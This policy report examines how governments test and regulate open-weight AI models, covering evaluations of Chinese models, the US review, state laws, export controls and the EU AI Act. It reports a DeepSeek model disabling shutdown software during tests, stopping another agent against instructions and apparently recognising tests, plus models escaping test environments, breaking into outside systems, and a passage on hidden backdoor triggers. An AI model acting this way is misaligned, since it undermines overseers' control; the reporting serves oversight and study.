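An F may mean that a company did few tests or that it published few. The Future of Life Institute relied mostly on public documents and a questionnaire, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. The institute also has its own policy views, and on one measure it rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though that measure does not count towards the grade for risk assessment.

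Even the best-graded companies had large gaps. None had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helped people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after broad use inside the company. Reviewers also criticised the power of OpenAI's leadership to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

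### Tests by governments

Governments have provided some of the missing evidence, especially about Chinese models. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. That November it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones.

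The Commerce Department has an interest in the outcome of these evaluations. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. CAISI's methods make its results more credible than that announcement might suggest. It ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and began by reproducing some of the developers' published scores, to make sure that a faulty set-up was not hurting the models' performance.

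#### GLM-5.2

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI checked this with an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent, a gap of 19 points. On a well-known public coding test, the gap was only about 12 points. An outside evaluator with private questions is therefore valuable even when the developer has published many scores.

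CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to write working exploits without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

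CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place for all these tests. It acknowledges that its safeguard results therefore give only a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is stronger on this point because Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals before measuring the model's abilities.

#### Kimi K3

The delay between K3's launch and the release of its weights gave UK AISI and CAISI (2026) time to publish their joint assessment four days before anyone could download the model. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the evaluators could run.

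One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent for turning them into exploits, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 also attacked "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The gap in skill may be larger than the gap in steps, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

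The open-weight model K3 had completed the whole "The Last Ones" attack by November 2026, in one of its ten attempts. It did so about three months after Claude Mythos Preview, sooner than a lag of 4 to 7 months would suggest. It was much less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had a route for the attacker built in on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

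K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes do not describe a version fine-tuned for hacking, so their results show what K3 could do as Moonshot offered it. A skilled attacker with access to the weights might be able to make it do more.

### Testing whether a model accepts shutdown

Most of these tests measure what a model can do when someone asks. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a private safety group in Beijing, examined what an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does without being asked. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the group ran 34 evaluations. In one, the model received a warning during a task that shutdown was imminent, and it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of the tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

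The fall to 2 per cent is encouraging because one extra instruction prevented nearly all the interference, but everyone who runs the model would have to know to add it. In a longer task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public service and said it received no money, free computing or special access from the company. It found the updated model safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, but warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The rate of interference in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests.

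### What the weights leave out

A model's public weight files contain only the final values of its parameters. Outsiders can't tell from them which documents the developer used, what tests it ran, or why it changed one version and released another.

Nobody can reliably work out from a model's weights what data it was trained on. Each document shifts many of the weights slightly, and later documents shift the same weights again. A researcher can sometimes get a model to recite a passage it has memorised, which shows that the passage was in the data. If the model doesn't recite a passage, it may still have learned from it. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that a developer removed dangerous biology papers or kept the answers to a public test out of the training data.

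Hidden behaviour is difficult to find for a different reason, which is that testers may not know what triggers it. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then write insecure code. The behaviour is in the weights, but testers would have to search for the phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years. Researchers can narrow the search by studying the model's internal activity, but they can't be sure of finding every such phrase.

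An outside tester who downloads the weights can measure a model's abilities and look for suspicious behaviour, but only the developer can explain where the training data came from, what it filtered out, which versions it tested and what the results were.

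## Voluntary review, state laws and trade controls in the United States

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to test a model, or to describe its tests, before publishing the weights. The federal government offers a voluntary review, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models. A few states require the largest developers to publish safety information, and the Commerce Department restricts exports of chips used to train and run the models.

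### The federal review

President Trump ordered the review in June 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave most of the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

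Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. According to Tech Policy Press, the final order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and a few other companies. A developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before release, in a version as close as possible to the planned one. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. "Trusted partners", whom the government has not named, also get early access to covered models.

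The White House did not publish the framework. Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By several accounts, the framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September.

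Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the government may need to classify the tests but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. He is right to separate the two, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test but would gain no similar advantage from knowing who reviews the model and for how long. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that classification may let the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Mitchell also reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, and outsiders might not find out if they did.

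### Why the review leaves out open-weight models

The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, which might make a safety review pointless, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said he wants American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice.

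A voluntary review was also unlikely to attract Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks the exclusion could still give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably doesn't want.

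The June order calls for tests of what models can do, which doesn't depend on whether they refuse dangerous requests. The argument about removable safeguards would be a good one if the government mainly tested for refusals. The government also has more reason to test an open-weight model before release, because that is its last chance to influence what people can download.

#### MacCarthy's case against the exclusion

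Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights is a business decision and should not exempt a company from reducing the model's risks. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, broke into an outside company's systems during a test because the firm running the test had mistakenly given it internet access. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from a review that would apply if Meta kept it closed.

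He is less convincing when he answers the objection about safeguards. He points out that people can also bypass a closed model's protections by fine-tuning it or distilling its answers into another model, but the company that hosts the model can notice the attempt and close the account. He doesn't need this argument, since a test of the model's abilities is useful whether or not its safeguards last.

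MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and to make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States. He thinks this would give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. His proposal goes much further than adding open-weight models to a voluntary review, and someone could reasonably support the review without the ban.

A review would cause a modest delay. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in the 11 days before Moonshot published its weights. Thirty days is longer, but still short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

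Some open-weight developers may want a review. Nolan reports that they don't know whether they can submit a model, and that some fear customers will turn to closed models that look "government-approved". The government could let them volunteer for review and keep testing Chinese models itself, as CAISI already does. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* similarly argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and recommends that the government build evidence about them.

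#### Other federal plans

Six companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish open-weight models, have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Part of the aim is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That could prevent accidents while a developer is training or testing a model, but it would do little about copies that other people have downloaded.

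In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier models. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that the public can question a civilian agency more easily than the national security services.

### State laws

A year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also covers developers based on training compute and revenue.

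A large developer covered by the California or New York law must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or faster if lives are in immediate danger. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

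Neither law requires a developer to get permission or to keep risk below a set level. New York's legislature had passed a version that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause, the one that could have stopped an open-weight release, removed in negotiations. Under the law she agreed to, a developer could publish a dangerous model as long as it made the required disclosures and followed its own framework.

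Both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law doesn't count the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless that information came from another AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that an earlier open-weight model gave the same advice. This deals with part of the moving-baseline problem, but only for information, not for skills like hacking.

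#### How the laws apply to published weights

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from either law. In California, "deploying" a model includes making it available for other people to copy or modify. An open-weight developer can write a framework and a risk report as easily as a closed-weight developer. It will have more trouble reporting incidents, because it can't see what people do with their copies and may learn of an attack only from the news. Unlike Senate Bill 1047, SB 53 doesn't hold a developer responsible for models that other people have fine-tuned, which removes one of open-weight developers' main objections to the earlier bill.

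The 10²⁶ threshold probably excludes even Kimi K3. At the usual six FLOP per active weight per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. If Moonshot used 20 trillion, the figure its head of enterprise business gave as an example, the training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total may be higher, since California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it would have to be about eight times this estimate for the law to apply.

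A foreign developer that crosses the threshold may be hard to punish. California has a good argument that its law applies to a developer that sells access to its model in the state, but one that only puts files online from Beijing could dispute whether a California court has jurisdiction over it. Even if the state won, the developer might have no American office or bank account from which to collect a fine. Neither law shifts the developer's duties to the American companies that host or download the model. In practice, the rules for open-weight releases mostly affect large American developers such as Meta.

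Both laws also leave out some important incidents. Axios points out that state laws don't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which didn't physically hurt anyone. The laws also may not last, because in December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for light national regulation, and the following month the department set up a task force to do so.

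### Export controls on models

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that applied export controls to model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a broad exception. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

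Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, notes that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Stopping the export of a closed model does little good when anyone can download a better one. But as open-weight models improved, the exemption would have covered more closed models. The rule had little effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

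The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls for its June 2026 order to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter two weeks later made exceptions for trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

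It is unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information they might produce. Anthropic complied anyway, and the episode helps explain why a closed developer might cooperate with a "voluntary" review.

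Export controls would be much less useful against GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in the same month. US export rules generally don't cover freely available information, and the weights came from China. Even for an American open-weight model, the controls would work only if the government required a licence before publication.

Such a licence could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts have generally expected officials who license speech to apply clear standards, decide quickly and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. If courts treated weights as speech, a secret threshold like the one in the federal review would be hard to defend.

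### Controls on chips and companies

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at a gap in its chip controls. A Chinese developer that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent remote access to them in a foreign data centre. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule limits sales to overseas data centres and requires exporters and data centres to check who owns or controls their customers.

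It also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the licences. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used some of its restricted chips in Thailand.

The rule could slow the training of future models, but it can do little to stop people from running existing ones. If K3's training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each H200 chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, Moonshot would have needed about 3,500 chips for 100 days. An outside user ran the finished model on 16 H200s. A government has a reasonable chance of noticing a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but it is less likely to notice one who uses 16, because almost any business could have that many.

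#### The Entity List

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer then better known as Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025. As Stan reported, the administration held off adding DeepSeek in June 2026.

The listing of Z.ai restricts what American firms supply to it, such as chips, but doesn't in itself forbid them to download what it publishes. After the listing, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, which had hundreds of thousands of downloads from Hugging Face, an American company. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as a way to cut off unlicensed American access to a company's models, but Z.ai's experience suggests that it does much less. Just Security calls the idea of using export controls to restrict what Americans get from abroad "puzzling".

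A listing may still make American businesses more cautious. National Law Review warns that a company can break export rules by the way it interacts with a Chinese model. For example, an engineer might need a licence to give a listed developer technical help with its model. But an attacker who has the weights can use the model without dealing with the developer.

### What the government can reach after publication

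Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right "chokepoints". The table lists the main places where the US government could apply pressure, using trade controls or other powers.

| Where a rule applies | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Slow the training of later models and make the largest ones harder to run | Chips already abroad, and models that run on ordinary computers |
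| Cloud companies | Stop American hosts from offering a model | Private servers and foreign hosts |
| Download sites | Remove the files from American platforms | Foreign sites and direct sharing |
| Public procurement | Keep a model out of government systems | Everyone else's systems |

No rule in the table would delete a copy that someone already has. But MacCarthy thinks a ban could work, because people need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and American law can apply to both. He compares a banned model to illegal guns and drugs, which some people still obtain but most ordinary customers avoid.

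His argument works best for a model as large as K3, because most of its American users depend on cloud companies that the government could order to stop offering it. Such an order would not affect a small model run on a home computer. Cloud companies would also find it much easier to stop offering K3 themselves than to detect a customer running it under another name on a rented server. To enforce a ban on private use, they would have to inspect what their customers run, which many businesses would resist.

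The download ban has a similar weakness. It would stop casual users, as Bengio and colleagues say of delisting, but others could still get the weights. LLaMA's weights spread in 2023 without Meta's permission, and a Chinese developer can offer its files on Chinese sites. MacCarthy accepts that people and facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and he wants an agreement with China to deal with them.

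The Commerce Department can also use its supply-chain rules to block technology from countries it considers adversaries. In a comparable case in 2024, it used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky also had to stop sending updates to American customers, but people who had already installed the program could legally keep it. Antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without updates, whereas a downloaded AI model can keep working just as well without them.

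Just Security lists emergency economic powers among the other options officials have raised. Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Anyone challenging a ban on published weights would probably try the same argument.

#### Deciding which models a ban covers

Even if a ban on Chinese models survived in court, officials would have to decide which models count as Chinese. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version that an American start-up had improved and a European company then hosted. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, has already built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Uren (2026), in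 *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Banning such models would disrupt American products, but exempting them would let a developer avoid the ban with some extra training.

*Where the Weight Lies*, by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), also examines whether a ban could work and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The June order gave other governments a reason to care about this control, because most of the world lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks and a downloadable model was one of the few alternatives that the US government could not switch off.

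A ban would also cost American businesses a lot. According to Uren, a November 2026 report by two House committees found that in August 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees wanted to keep Chinese models off sensitive government networks and recommended building up American open-weight alternatives.

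Procurement rules are the easiest of these measures to enforce, because the government controls its own systems and can set conditions for its suppliers. Agencies could start by requiring precautions that some companies already take, and apply them to open-weight models from any country. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats a Chinese model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks that nobody has altered the files.

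## The European Union's open-source exemption and its limits

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into products, and to test the most capable ones. No US federal law does this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, offering a model for download in the EU places it on the market there, just as selling access does. A company in Beijing that puts weights online for Europeans therefore has to comply.

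The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. K3's training probably took more than a hundred times that much. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the duties, unless the model presents systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

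### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
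| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

According to the Act's preamble, publishing a model's weights, design and instructions for use already gives outsiders some of the information the documentation would contain. The preamble is right that this reveals little about the training data, so the Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of that data.

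The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because openness does not prevent that kind of danger. Access to a model's design may help a business decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model to attack a hospital. In the European Commission's text, *Article 53* states this limit in one sentence, with no exception for non-profit or small developers.

### What counts as open source

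The Commission set out its reading of the exemption in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer also can't charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a licence requiring payment for commercial use fails this condition. So does collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no money from it.

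This definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in one respect, because a developer can keep its training code private and publish only a summary of its data. But it excludes many models that people call open source. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Meta could not rely on the exemption for those models.

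The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that interprets the Act differently would probably have to defend its interpretation in court.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Compute is a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. If Moonshot trained K3 on 20 trillion tokens, the training took about a quarter more compute than the EU threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model trained with about a third of the threshold amount.

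A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a training run of K3's size knows from the start that it will reach the threshold, so its notice would be due long before training ended. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

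#### Contesting the presumption

The developer can argue in its notice that the model doesn't belong in this class, mainly by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a developer that ignored them while waiting for the decision would already be in breach.

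Open-weight developers have a plausible case here, since their models usually trail the best closed ones. Moonshot could point out that K3 did much worse than the best American models in the simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran.

The Commission should be slow to accept that argument. K3 completed the attack once, and the existence of a better model does not make a small company with weak defences any safer from K3. The comparison also leaves out what happens after release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that, under the Act, systemic risk can depend on how a developer distributes a model and whether people can remove its safeguards.

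#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A successor to R1 that achieved frontier-level results with a modest training run would be an obvious candidate.

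An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model, including its size, its benchmark results, how independently it can act and how widely people use it. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold suits hosted services better than downloaded models, because a company running the weights on its own servers doesn't have to register with anybody. For an open-weight model, the Commission would have to rely more on test results. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

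### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Someone who fine-tunes the model also becomes a provider if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document just what it changed and what data it used to do so.

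Open-weight developers often don't publish their training compute, so the guidelines include a fallback threshold. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* puts it at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

Hardly anyone who modifies a large model will reach the higher threshold. A team with 47 H200 chips, roughly the minimum for full fine-tuning of K3, would have to train continuously for more than five years to reach it. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Training K3 on 305 million tokens, the amount of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own filtered models, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

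As intended, the rule spares a hospital that adapts a model to its own medical notes. It also means that a person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result has no duties as a provider, however dangerous the new version is. Other laws may still apply to that person, but under these rules only the original developer has to consider such changes, and it must do so before publishing the model.

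A company can become the provider without changing the model. Under the guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not give people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

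### What the Code of Practice requires before weights go public

The Act states the duties for systemic risk in general terms. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

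Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and releases the model only if its risk stays within that limit. The developer must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its tests should elicit as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, and in most cases it must use independent evaluators. It then sends a report on the model and the reasons for releasing it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

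The chapter doesn't forbid publishing weights, but it makes doing so much harder by requiring safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and requiring developers to take their method of release into account. A developer that keeps its weights private can meet this requirement with filters and account checks. A developer that publishes them can't rely on trained refusals, because these are so easily removed. It would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the ability is too weak to matter once the refusals are gone.

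The developer can also release a model in stages. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users, widening access as evidence comes in, and not offering the weights for download at first. Moonshot first offered K3 only as a hosted service for 11 days, which amounted to a short staged release, whatever the company's reasons.

Publishing weights also complicates a developer's duty to monitor its model after release. The developer has to rely on indirect signs, such as malware that uses the model, discussions on public forums and reports from outside researchers.

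The Code is easier on open releases in one respect, because a developer has to protect its weights from theft only until it publishes them. The Code also exempts a closed model from the security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. As with the Biden administration's export rule, more closed models would become exempt as open-weight models improve.

#### Who has signed

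Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

Mistral is the most relevant signatory here because it publishes the weights of many of its models. It had no public safety framework in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell from this whether it broke its promise. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish a summary only where that helps to deal with the risk.

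### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, an article from The Legal 500 (2026), confirms that amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in force. Models already on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, so the duties applied to it immediately, but the Commission could not have fined it for another six days.

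According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to correct problems and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure could be the more serious threat to a developer with little revenue, if the Commission could collect it. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

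#### The first requests

Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August and confirmed on 1 September that they had gone to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data.

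The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their special duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the AI Office much more demanding than it had been before August.

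An ordinary open-weight developer has most reason to worry about the copyright requests. These went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The open-source exemption does not remove the duty to publish this summary. Moonshot, which has kept K3's training data secret, would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

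In an interview published on 9 October in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, but she didn't name them. The Commission also hasn't revealed whether it questioned Mistral, so there is no publicly known enforcement step against a named open-weight specialist.

Closed developers are under the most visible pressure. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that escaped from their test environments. Developers have to report serious incidents, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission always sends requests first and may then investigate.

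#### Testing Chinese models without asking

EU bodies have begun to test Chinese open-weight models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) relays a Politico report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is comparing them with American and European models. The Centre runs the models on its own secure machines and has not negotiated special access with the developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also experimenting with several Chinese models.

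The Commission needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order to test a closed model with its refusals removed. If the weights are published, the Commission's scientists can remove the refusals themselves and measure the model's abilities, and the developer can't limit the tests. If they found frontier-level abilities in a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would have the evidence to designate it as posing systemic risk, but the model would already be available for anyone to download.

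### Whether the Commission can recall published weights

The Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in "extreme cases", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September in response to a question about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order by switching a model off in Europe. Critics of applying the same power to open-weight models object that a recall can't remove copies people have already made on servers around the world.

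Regulators can't retrieve every copy of a model file once it has been released, and the AI Act gives them only partial power over the companies that host the model and the businesses that use it. The power to order a recall applies to the model's provider. The Commission could tell Moonshot to take down its own copies of K3 and close its hosted service to Europeans. But storing the files doesn't make Hugging Face K3's provider, so the Commission would need some other law to make it delete them.

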